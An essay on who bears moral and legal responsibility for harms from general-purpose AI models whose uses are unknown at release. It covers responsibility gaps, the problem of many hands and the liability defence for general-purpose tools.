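# Who Is Responsible for AI Systems Built Before Their Uses Are Known

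## Intended use, the parties involved and the kinds of responsibility

Engineers usually decide what a machine is for before they build it. They design and test it for that use and supply instructions, and if something goes wrong, investigators can compare what happened with what the maker planned. A general-purpose AI model, however, can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The organisation that trains it, called its developer, usually does so before anyone has decided on most of its uses, which customers and the public find later.

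Philosophers, lawyers, standards bodies and AI companies have all written about who must take care when an AI system is built before its uses are known, and who must answer if someone gets hurt. It is less clear whether they agree. Much of their vocabulary comes from older products, so it helps to start with one.

### A product with a known use

An infusion pump delivers fluids, such as drugs, into a patient's body in a controlled way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews pumps before they go on sale, and *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) is its guidance for manufacturers. Most of the guidance is recommendations, which manufacturers do not have to follow if they satisfy the law in another way.

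The manufacturer first states the pump's intended use: where it will run, the route by which fluid enters the body, which patients it is for, and any special function, such as pain relief that patients control themselves. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard on managing the risks of such products, ties intended use to the "specifications, instructions and information provided by the manufacturer", so the manufacturer's own documents determine what the product is for.

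The manufacturer then lists what could go wrong for those patients and operators under those conditions. The FDA gives dozens of examples, including air in the line, interference from a mobile phone, and a pump placed so far above the patient that gravity pushes the drug in. It also tells manufacturers to consider "predictable misuse". A nurse may bypass a software limit on the dose because the limit does not suit the treatment. Staff may ignore warnings that appear too often, and at home a child or a pet may tamper with the pump. Hazards like these can exist even when every part works as specified.

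Engineers use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which ISO defines as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2021), in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards*, distinguish it from abuse, which is use that the manufacturer could not reasonably anticipate or that the user knows to be unlawful. Outside fields such as security, they do not expect manufacturers to design for abuse. They judge what is foreseeable from accident records, common knowledge of how people behave, and past experience with the same or a similar product.

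The manufacturer then tests the pump against the list. The FDA recommends checking how accurately the pump delivers fluid at the limits of its settings and under the temperatures and pressures expected in use. It also recommends having representative users try out the instructions. The manufacturer can present the results as a safety assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the pump adequately addresses the hazards of its intended use. Finally, the manufacturer writes the labelling, which covers directions for use, warnings, alarm limits and the fluids tested with the pump.

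From then on, an operator who departs from the instructions may have to answer for it. Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a hospital technician who switches off the safety alarms on a respirator, and suggests that in some circumstances the user, or the organisation that bought the device, is ultimately responsible. But the manufacturer remains partly responsible for predictable departures. If staff muffle an alarm because it goes off constantly, the FDA treats that as a hazard for the manufacturer to deal with. Under ISO's standard, anyone who changes a device's intended use without acting for the original manufacturer, and offers the modified device under their own name, should count as its manufacturer.

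None of this prevents every accident. The FDA wrote its guidance after a series of recalls and injury reports, in some of which the manufacturer had listed the cause as "unknown". Later analysis traced many of them to design faults. Such faults are much easier to trace when the design can be checked against a stated use.

### A model without one

Now suppose that a developer tries to follow the same steps with a large language model, a general-purpose model that reads and writes text.

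Stating the intended use is already difficult. The developer can write that the model is for a wide range of language tasks, which is true but rules out almost nothing. (European Union law uses the term "intended purpose", which depends on the same kind of statement.) Listing hazards is even harder. A developer can list failures, such as the model sometimes inventing facts, but whether a failure is a hazard depends on where the output is used. An invented fact is a nuisance in a birthday speech but could kill someone in a note about a patient's medicines.

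Foreseeable misuse is also hard to apply as a standard when a system is built before its uses are known, because misuse is a departure from an intended use and people judge foreseeability from experience with similar products. For the first model of a new kind, that experience doesn't exist. This difficulty shrinks with time, since a developer releasing its fifth chatbot knows a good deal about what people did with the previous four.

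A drug pump has to be accurate enough for the range within which the drug is both safe and effective. A model whose task nobody has chosen can still be tested, but there is no equivalent tolerance to test it against. Responsibility usually passes to an operator, such as a hospital or a bank, when it departs from the developer's stated limits, and this cannot happen if the developer states no clear limits. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) argues that if the creator of a pre-trained model leaves its intended use under-specified, and smaller companies adapt it for their own purposes, part of the blame for resulting harm could fall on the creator. It also admits that it is hard to separate the creator's duty to state a component's limits from the adopter's duty to check that the component suits the job.

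A general-purpose model differs from the pump in degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that people often use technologies in ways the designers did not foresee. This is true of pumps too, but unforeseen uses make up a small share of a pump's use and can make up most of a general-purpose model's.

### Developer, deployer and user

Several organisations usually stand between the people who train a model and the people it affects. The *deployer* puts the model, or a product built on it, into use for some purpose, often after adapting it. The *user* operates the product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the *recipient*, who experiences the system's effects but had no part in producing them.

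In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) describes such a chain. A company sells hospitals a tool that examines X-rays for signs of lung cancer. It buys a speech-recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate comments into the report. The speech company is the model's developer, the toolmaker and the hospital are its deployers, the doctor is a user, and the patient is a recipient who may never learn that the model exists.

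Each of these parties knows something that the others need. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how people will use them. Users understand their own use best, and so what is at stake if the system fails, but may not know about failure modes that someone identified further up the chain. Deployers, who are in between, fit the model to the setting where harm can happen, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. In the hospital example, the speech company may know how often its model mishears unusual words, and the doctor knows which misheard words would be dangerous, so neither can estimate the risk alone.

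Reed and colleagues give three reasons why information about risks does not simply pass down the chain. Companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' technologies interact, and so appear only when someone uses the finished system. AI agents complicate this further because they choose their own means to a goal that the user sets, so even the user no longer knows exactly what the system will do.

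Information also has to pass from deployers back to suppliers. Brown points out that a deployer who spots a fault often lacks the access or capability to repair it, and needs a way to report it to the supplier who can. The way a developer releases a model also affects what it can learn. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can, at least in principle, see some of what customers do with it, but if it lets anyone download the model, it mostly cannot.

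This account of divided knowledge is a legal argument, not a survey of companies, so it does not establish how wide the division is in any given industry. Microsoft, which sells AI models and services, funded the research by Reed and colleagues, who take responsibility for its views. The funding is relevant to their conclusion that a regulated business using AI should remain primarily responsible, though they also want regulators to take account of the risks that developers and deployers create.

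### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people who disagree about AI companies are sometimes just using different ones.

*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty, held before anything has happened, to see that something goes well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn. A programmer was asked to write software to move an X-ray device up and down a pole. He solved the problem he was given but did not consider that a patient might be underneath. A technician later lowered the device to tabletop height, and it crushed a patient. Gotterbarn thinks the programmer had a duty to consider such circumstances, whether or not any law required it.

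*Backward-looking responsibility* arises after the event and takes at least three forms. Blame is a judgement that someone caused harm by acting wrongly or carelessly. Answerability is a duty to explain what happened to those affected, whether or not the person or company that owes the explanation is to blame. A developer might owe a bereaved family an account of how its model behaved even if nobody there did anything wrong. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, warned in the 1990s that people tend to stop looking for who is liable once they have found one party to pay, so everyone else escapes responsibility. She wanted everyone connected with an outcome to answer for it. She also noticed that software companies had become skilled at avoiding liability through licences that asserted ownership of a program and disclaimed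 responsibility for its performance.

People are normally to blame for a harm only if they had some control over the outcome and knew, or were in a position to know, that harm might follow. Philosophers usually add that they must have been free to act. Applied strictly, these conditions excuse almost everyone involved. The developer does not control the use and did not know about it, while the deployer and the user did not know about the flaw. Some philosophers conclude that learning machines create a responsibility gap, where someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions.

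But Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, a study of failures in large organisations, accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil company executive who did not foresee that a particular drilling crew would skip a particular procedure still has no such excuse if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because the crew had strong incentives to hurry. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model developer that does not know a certain clinic will rely on its model but has every reason to expect that some clinics will.

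How much a developer should have known also depends on how new the technology is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and lost control of it when it spread far faster than expected. It was at least debatable whether the programmer had been negligent, because hardly anyone had experience with worms at the time, but nobody would accept that excuse today.

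### The problem of many hands

It can be difficult to say who is responsible for a result even when several people plainly did something wrong. This is known as the problem of many hands, which Thompson (1980) described in government, where many officials contribute in different ways to a single decision. Nissenbaum later listed it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing, along with accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and licences that claim ownership without liability.

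The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. They could not blame any one person, since each failing might have been harmless without the others. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that she had learned to ignore them.

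Responsibility can be hard to assign even when a system's intended use is clear, as it was for the Therac-25. General-purpose models make this harder, because a product may contain a model built by many contributors, and the deployer may be unable to identify them all. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing harms in such cases as a technical challenge that people can address.

Thompson also rejects the number of contributors as an excuse. He considers the defence, familiar from competition between AI companies, that "If I don't do it, someone else will." If that excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. He proposes that an organisation or a government assign responsibility in advance, by naming particular people to watch for defects in how the organisation works and to make or recommend changes. If they neglect that task, everyone knows whom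 to blame, however many others contributed to the disaster. Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but concedes that the two can conflict, since the best information tends to come from insiders.

### What a shared framework would have to settle

Any working system of accountability, Cooper and colleagues argue, has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. They adapt this list from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who was mainly interested in officials explaining themselves to a body that can question and perhaps punish them. For models whose uses are still unknown, the list needs to cover duties before any harm as well. That gives four questions:

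1. **Who must take care before the uses are known?** With a pump it is the manufacturer. With a model, the developer is there from the start but cannot see the uses, and the deployer who can see them may arrive years later.
2. **What must they do?** An ordinary hazard analysis needs a setting and a group of users. A duty on developers has to consist of things they can do without either, or require them to go and find out.
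3. **Who answers for harm afterwards, and by what standard?** A party might have to pay only if it was careless, or pay regardless of fault, or simply explain what happened.
4. **Who can enforce this?** The FDA can inspect a pump manufacturer before it clears a product for sale. Where no regulator, court or customer has comparable power over a developer, the developer's duties depend on its own goodwill.

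## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm a learning machine causes. His examples were elevators, a Mars vehicle and a robotic pet. He wrote long before anyone could buy access to a general-purpose model, but philosophers still start from his paper when they discuss responsibility for AI.

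### Matthias's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they controlled, which means that they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the manufacturer or the operator usually has that control.
3. A machine that goes on learning while people use it changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
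4. For some of what the machine does, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he means this to apply to compensation as well as blame.

The second step depends on the operating manual. In Matthias's account, a manual describes what a device will do in normal operation, so operators can predict how it will respond and decide what to do with it. Control and responsibility therefore pass from the manufacturer to the operator. If the device then does something outside its specification, the operator no longer has full control, and the manufacturer is responsible.

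The manual does not have to be written down. Almost everyone knows how to use a candle and what it will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down the house is responsible for the fire. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects a candle to explode.

Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents involving older machines. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common.

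Matthias's clearest example is the elevators in some high-rise buildings, which learn from the building's traffic to reduce waiting times. If there were a week-long conference on the 34th floor, a good system would start leaving idle elevators there, and would stop once the conference was over. It learns to do this by trial and error, so some of what it tries will be wrong. Matthias concludes that errors are an unavoidable feature of such a system, whereas in an ordinary program every error is a mistake by the programmer.

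Suppose this elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a business meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this wait. The manufacturer may even be able to prove mathematically that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but the proof would not help it predict one passenger's wait on a given day. Matthias writes that when a Mars vehicle steers itself into a hole, no human command caused the mishap, and the elevator's operator could say the same.

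In a footnote, Matthias adds that the manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* such elevators if the manual does not properly warn of their dangers. He calls this "a different point" and says there may have been no safer system to sell. But Matthias concedes a lot here, because the manufacturer knew that an elevator that learns by trial and error would eventually strand somebody, even if it could not have foreseen this particular wait. It could have warned the building's owners, or added a fixed rule that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes. A manufacturer that did neither has done something wrong, and the machine's learning does not excuse it.

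Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". As Oimann and Tollon (2025) explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Sparrow thinks such a weapon could be competent enough to excuse its developers and commanders from responsibility, yet not competent enough to be responsible itself. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, and called for changes in moral practice and law. He told The Irish Times, in *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules.

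### How well the argument fits present models

Matthias's elevator keeps learning after delivery, but most language models do not. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and those weights usually stay the same while people use it. If a chatbot seems to remember someone, the product has usually stored notes and passes them to the model with the next question. The developer may later train a new version on people's conversations, but it can test that version too. So a model developer can test exactly what its customers will use, which the elevator manufacturer could not.

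Other parts of the argument do not depend on learning after delivery. Matthias points out that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its weights, so people have to give it test inputs and see what it does. (Researchers have since found partial ways to look inside.) He also notes that a software agent acts where its creator cannot see it, so the creator may not hear of a fault until much later. Both points still apply to many current systems.

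However, everyone knows what Matthias's elevator is for, and only its behaviour is hard to predict. With a general-purpose model, the uses can be hard to predict too. Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to shorten patients' notes, and the chatbot leaves out an allergy. The developer knew that its model sometimes omits details, and the clinic knew what it was using the chatbot for, which is the division of knowledge that Reed and colleagues describe. This gap is easier to fix than Matthias's, because the two organisations could in principle tell each other what they know.

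Matthias also describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but it raises more false alarms as a result. He excuses the programmer for a false alarm provided everyone clearly knew the machine's limitations beforehand, since society has then chosen to accept the risk. This excuse does not cover the developer in the clinic case, because nobody has chosen to accept the risk of a use that nobody has thought of.

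Matthias's point about the manual fits general-purpose models better than his point about learning does. A developer can publish advice and a list of forbidden uses, but it cannot set out how the model will respond to everything people might ask. If the manual is what gives the operator control, then the operator of a general-purpose model never has full control. This applies his argument to models he did not write about.

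Applying the argument to an AI model leads to one of two conclusions. Perhaps the developer keeps control and is therefore responsible for far more than the manufacturer of a pump would be. Or perhaps nobody has control, because the developer cannot predict the model's responses either, and a responsibility gap opens on the day of release even if the model learns nothing more. The candle example supports the first conclusion, since Matthias holds the manufacturer responsible for the explosion without asking whether it was predictable. The elevator example supports the second. The difference seems to be that an exploding candle is defective, while an elevator that makes some mistakes is working as designed. Somebody has to say what a model is supposed to do before that distinction can be applied to it.

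A deployer can find out how reliable a system is for its own use. If a clinic tests its chatbot on a thousand old records, finds out how often it leaves out an allergy, and tells staff what to check, the clinic has in effect written the manual that the chatbot lacked. It would then be fair to hold the clinic responsible as Matthias holds operators responsible. This works less well for a deployer without the skill or money to run such tests.

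### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias is mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI threatens at least four kinds of responsibility and that learning is only one of the causes.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | There is nobody whom it is fair to blame for a harm. | A partly automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. |
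| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their own decisions to each other. | A doctor uses an AI tool and cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. |
| Public accountability | Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. | A US state allocates welfare benefits with software whose private supplier cannot or will not explain its mistakes. |
| Active responsibility | People who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it. | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that reducing her product's harmful effects is not her job. |

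Active responsibility concerns future conduct, unlike culpability and the two kinds of accountability, which concern the past. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that nobody had previously discussed a gap in active responsibility as a separate problem.

They do not ask what happens when a system's uses are unknown, but their categories help to answer that question. The gap in active responsibility appears first, because it concerns duties that exist before any harm. A developer that does not know who will rely on its model cannot easily tell whom it needs to protect. It may conclude, like the manager in the example, that preventing harm is the job of whoever chooses the use. Engineers who accept the duty may still lack the information to act on it.

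A culpability gap can also arise when a model causes harm in a use the developer did not expect, but only if, as Thompson requires, the developer's ignorance was not negligent.

Unknown uses have less effect on accountability. The doctor's difficulty comes from the tool's opacity, so she would have it even with a tool built for exactly that diagnosis. Still, in one form of the moral accountability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, engineers find it hard to discuss with each other what their work is for. This form does seem relevant, because such discussions are unlikely to become easier when a product has no particular purpose. The gap in public accountability arises when power to decide moves from officials who meet citizens to software engineers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. This can happen whether or not the software has a fixed use. A city that adapts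 a general-purpose model to screen benefit claims has chosen that use itself, so it can be expected to explain why, even if the developer never thought of it.

*Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) uses the same categories and concludes that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility, but not in culpability. If that is right, Matthias's original problem matters least.

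### Being careless with an unpredictable machine

Suppose an engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle. Once she sends it out, she cannot control it or predict precisely what it will do, and she makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures some bystanders. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, thinks she is plainly to blame, because she knew the vehicle was unpredictable and sent it out anyway.

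Königs defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a system's autonomy is the reason nobody can justly be blamed for what it did. He does not deny that gaps could occur, but he argues that they cannot occur when someone has been careless or malicious, so he asks people who believe in gaps to say when they do. They need to identify conduct that would deserve blame if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but not if the machine were autonomous. He thinks nobody has yet described such a case clearly. On this view, the manufacturer of Matthias's elevator is either to blame for poor warnings and missing limits, or was careful but unlucky, as the manufacturer of any machine that causes an accident might be.

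Königs also doubts that gaps would do much damage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can avoid blame will take less care. Königs replies that people who take less care are exactly the ones who can still be blamed, made to pay or punished. He answers Sparrow that an army can show respect for its enemies in other ways, such as building monuments to the dead, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a message of respect.

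Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree with part of this. They think it is fair to blame a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon that then unlawfully kills civilians, or the manager of a car company who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They consider it more controversial to blame the technology's developers, who have less say in managerial decisions. That reservation makes sense for an individual engineer, but much less for a company that both trains a model and decides to release it.

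The difficulty with Königs's reply is the idea of due care. In his example, it is easy to see what the engineer should have done, because she knows what the vehicle is for and that it will move among people. He also stipulates that she designs, builds, programs and operates the vehicle alone, to set aside the problem of many hands. A developer of a general-purpose model may not know what it will be used for or who will operate it. The developer must obviously still take care, but it is much harder to say what that would involve.

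Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar objection to Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge. People accept that a bridge may occasionally collapse with nobody to blame, if everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if developers kept the risk as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. They also worry about letting experts set the standard, since experts may honestly believe that they did all that could be expected. They note that courts have become less willing to rely only on doctors' opinions about what counts as medical negligence.

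In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) goes further than Königs and denies that technology creates a gap at all. He disagrees with pessimists who want to scale back or halt AI systems, and with optimists who think we can bridge the gap. In his view, moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies.

The weak point of this kind of view is that practices can change for the worse. Oimann and Tollon give the example of a society that starts to hold young children morally responsible. Doing so would not make the children responsible. Similarly, people might get used to blaming whichever nurse or clerk was using the model, and this could be unfair however common it became. Defenders usually reply that reactions like blame also have to be fitting, but then they have to explain what makes them fitting.

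Oimann and Tollon think that an older disagreement about what makes people responsible explains much of the dispute over whether AI creates responsibility gaps. Some philosophers believe that people are responsible because of facts about them, such as whether they had control. Others believe that our practices of holding each other responsible determine who is responsible. Among the authors Oimann and Tollon examined, everyone who believed in responsibility gaps was in the first group. If Oimann and Tollon are right, more information about how AI systems work will not resolve the dispute.

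### An older problem

Other replies accept that there is something to explain but deny that AI is the source of it. In *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, Demirtas agrees with Matthias that nobody is responsible for what AI does. Demirtas holds that the consequences of our actions make no difference to our responsibility, and that what an AI system does is at most a consequence of somebody's actions. This argument does not depend on learning and applies equally to older technologies, so the gap is not new. Demirtas does not find it troubling, because we can still justly punish people, hold them accountable or require them to make amends when AI causes harm.

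An appealing implication of this is that two developers who release similar models with equal care are equally responsible, even if only one of the models hurts someone through a use nobody foresaw, because the difference between them is luck. We should judge how each developer behaved before the release. But presumably only the developer whose model hurt someone owes compensation, and it can't be because that developer is more responsible. Demirtas therefore needs another reason why only that developer should pay, and that reason has to settle most of the questions that people expected responsibility to settle.

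Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap is one of two familiar problems, depending on what kind of agency we think AI has. Either the harm results from the contributions of many individuals and is a case of many hands, or we stop looking for responsible individuals and accept that a group can itself be responsible.

Many harms from general-purpose models look like this, since a developer, several deployers and a user may each have contributed, but it is less clear that all of them do. Königs's engineer works alone. If she had been careful and her vehicle had still injured someone, no group would have been involved, yet we could still ask whether she was responsible. Giving the problem a familiar name also doesn't make it easier to solve. A company can appoint someone to watch for its own defects, as Thompson recommends, but a developer and thousands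 of customers it has never met have no shared management to make such an appointment, and they hardly count as a group that acts together.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones. In an epistemic responsibility gap, it is hard to identify who is to blame. In a control misalignment, control over a system is not distributed as it should be. The distinction is useful for general-purpose models because the two problems have different remedies. If a patient cannot find out which company's model misheard a doctor's dictation, better records would help. If a hospital has found the fault but only the speech company can repair it, either the hospital needs more control or the company needs a duty to act.

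### Too many people responsible

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, there are usually too many responsible people instead of too few. He begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer. He could answer briefly that he did his best, that he failed, and that the failure was beyond his control.

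Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. "Strict" means that it does not depend on fault. People are answerable for a harm if they meet two conditions:

- They caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
- They already had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

The lorry driver meets both conditions, because he hit the child and every driver has a duty to guard against hitting people. He remains answerable even though he fulfilled that duty as well as anyone could.

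To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason for doing something does not disappear when we fail to do it. For example, parents who have failed to take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver cannot undo the accident, so he should do the next best thing, and Kiener thinks answering to the family is an important part of that. Kiener admits the argument is not conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation of what people owe each other after such an accident.

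Now suppose an AI system is driving the lorry when it hits a pedestrian. Software engineers wrote the programs that control the lorry's movements. Other staff tested the AI system, checked that it met official standards, designed the alerts it shows its user, and estimated the risk that several systems would fail at once. The user was supposed to stay alert and take over if necessary. Kiener asks which of these people meet his two conditions.

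Many of the people involved contributed to the accident. Kiener gives a simplified example involving an engineer, Carol, and a vehicle owner, Dan. Carol's software speeds the vehicle up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has bought tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the vehicle speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so Carol and Dan both contributed to it and must both answer for it. Kiener thinks each person remains answerable even as more people become involved, though those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer. But if Carol had only designed a backup system that never came into operation, she would not be answerable for the crash, even if the backup would have failed too.

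Most of these people also had a relevant duty. Everyone who develops or uses a driverless lorry has to guard against it hitting people, and each role brings further duties. Engineers should build in fail-safes, testers should try unusual situations, and users should keep to the prescribed limits. The pedestrian's family could therefore demand an answer from many people.

It is not feasible to hold everyone on the list answerable, but picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that some people could volunteer. If an executive at the lorry company declares that she takes responsibility, the family can direct their questions to her without treating her unfairly, because she was already answerable and has agreed to be singled out. Companies may not volunteer very often, though. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that when nobody seems to be responsible, responsibility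 should be assigned primarily according to who had control over the prerequisites of the outcome and who expected to benefit personally. With a general-purpose model, this could easily mean both the developer and the deployer, so the list would be shorter but responsibility would still have to be divided between them.

An obvious objection to Kiener is that there may still be nobody to blame. He replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both missing and needed. Once people reliably answer to those they have harmed, he is not sure what we would still need blame for, although he accepts that blame may be appropriate if their answers reveal a fault. This is optimistic, because a family that has lost its income may want an explanation but also needs money, and Kiener says that people who are answerable can avoid liability by showing that they took proper care.

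His second condition is harder to apply when nobody knows what a system will be used for. The duty has to concern a specific type of harm, and Kiener understands it as a duty to guard against the risks normally associated with an activity. Everyone knows that lorries can hit people, but there is no comparable list of harms normally associated with training a language model. If we describe the harm in the clinic case as "a patient has an allergic reaction because of a shortened note", the developer may have had no duty to guard against it, and so would not be answerable. If we describe it as "someone relied on text from which the model had left out something important", the developer surely had such a duty. Kiener's account does not settle which description to use, though the narrower one becomes harder to defend once developers have heard of clinics using chatbots in this way.

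### What the disputants agree on

Despite these disagreements, several of these philosophers accept that a machine's unpredictability does not excuse people's carelessness. Königs says so directly, and Kiener would allow blame when an inquiry reveals a fault. Matthias comes close in his footnote about unadvertised dangers. According to Königs, even Sparrow seems to admit at one point that negligence deserves blame. Some laws now contain a related rule barring the defence that an AI system acted by itself.

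Some writers also agree that the absence of blame does not settle what happens to the victim. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Demirtas thinks people may owe reparations, and Königs suggests it could be fair to make people pay for damage even if they were not to blame. Kiener adds the duty to explain. So a person can consistently believe that Matthias's gap exists and that a developer should compensate people its model has injured.

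Much less has been settled about what care requires before anyone knows how a system will be used. The examples in this debate are mostly vehicles, weapons, elevators and diagnostic tools. Their builders knew roughly what the machines would do and whom they might hurt, and could at least have started a list of precautions.

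## The argument that makers of general-purpose tools do not answer for their uses

A company that makes hammers does not have to list every use people might find for them. Some buyers will use a hammer to break into a house or attack someone, but hardly anyone thinks the manufacturer should answer for that. Some people in the AI field say the same about developers of general-purpose models. If they are right, it matters much less that nobody can say what care a developer owes before the uses are known, because most of that care is other people's responsibility.

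### The defence

A compiler, a program that turns the code people write into instructions a computer can run, is a closer comparison. People use the same compilers to build hospital systems and viruses. The compiler's maker cannot foresee every program people will write. It also could not make a version that handles only harmless programs, because harmful ones consist of the same kinds of instructions. For example, software that locks a victim's files for ransom encrypts them much as backup software does. The person who writes a program knows what it is for and can decide not to write it, so that person should answer for what it does.

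The defence covers harm that results from a user's choice, but not harm from defects. If the head flies off a hammer in ordinary use, the manufacturer is responsible, just as Matthias's candle maker is responsible for an explosion.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) supports the technical part of the defence. It argues that there is no simple or reliable way to stop people from ever using a computer to invade privacy or design a dangerous molecule without removing the flexibility that makes computers useful. The computer scientist Ed Felten calls the belief that such uses can be blocked without this loss the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer".

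Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes an economic argument by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. Howard compares a model's creator to the developer of a web browser, a calculator or a word processor, who cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with the product. If the law made these developers liable for such harm, Howard thinks, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create such tools. He would instead regulate risky applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

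The economist Avi Goldfarb gives a related reason for caution in *Consumer Protection for General Purpose Technologies* (2026). He argues that early decisions about rules and enforcement have an outsized effect on innovation, because the industries that produce a general-purpose technology and the industries that apply it prompt each other to innovate. But he adds that researchers know little about how policy affects this cycle, so his argument cannot show that any particular rule would do more harm than good.

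*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that American law already gives providers of general-purpose "platform" technologies significant or near-total protection from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful injury) when the injury comes from misuse. It says that holding them liable for all such misuse would, taken to the limit, make them pay for "the negative externalities of civilization itself". An electricity company, for instance, would have to pay for crimes that people planned under electric light.

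That comparison is persuasive, but it concerns misuse. The clinic whose chatbot left out a patient's allergy did not misuse the chatbot, because it used it to shorten text, which the chatbot was sold to do. The developer might reply that nobody should have relied on the chatbot for medical notes, and the clinic might answer that the chatbot did the job it was sold for badly. When a product has no stated purpose, its developer can describe almost any defect as a bad choice by the user.

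A broad exemption would also remove one of the few legal checks on developers in the United States. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes pre-release regulation as weak and expects tort law to be the main means of governing the most advanced AI until that changes.

### Why other uses should matter

In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find the defence intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some of its uses are harmful. They treat generality as a persuasive excuse in some circumstances but not others, and examine generative AI on that basis.

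Good uses don't normally excuse bad ones. A company that sells fertiliser and, separately, an illegal poison cannot excuse the poison by pointing to the crops its fertiliser has helped to grow. A hammer's good uses count in its manufacturer's defence because the manufacturer cannot supply them without also supplying the bad ones. The defence therefore depends more on whether the maker could have separated the good uses from the bad than on how many uses the tool has.

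A maker's responsibility also depends on what the maker could foresee. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024), which is about civilian AI systems that end up in wars, argues that developers bear some responsibility for any reasonably foreseeable use, even one they did not want, just as someone who throws a rock at a person's head cannot escape blame by refusing to think about what will happen. Developers may be absolved if they take active steps to make the foreseeable outcome less likely.

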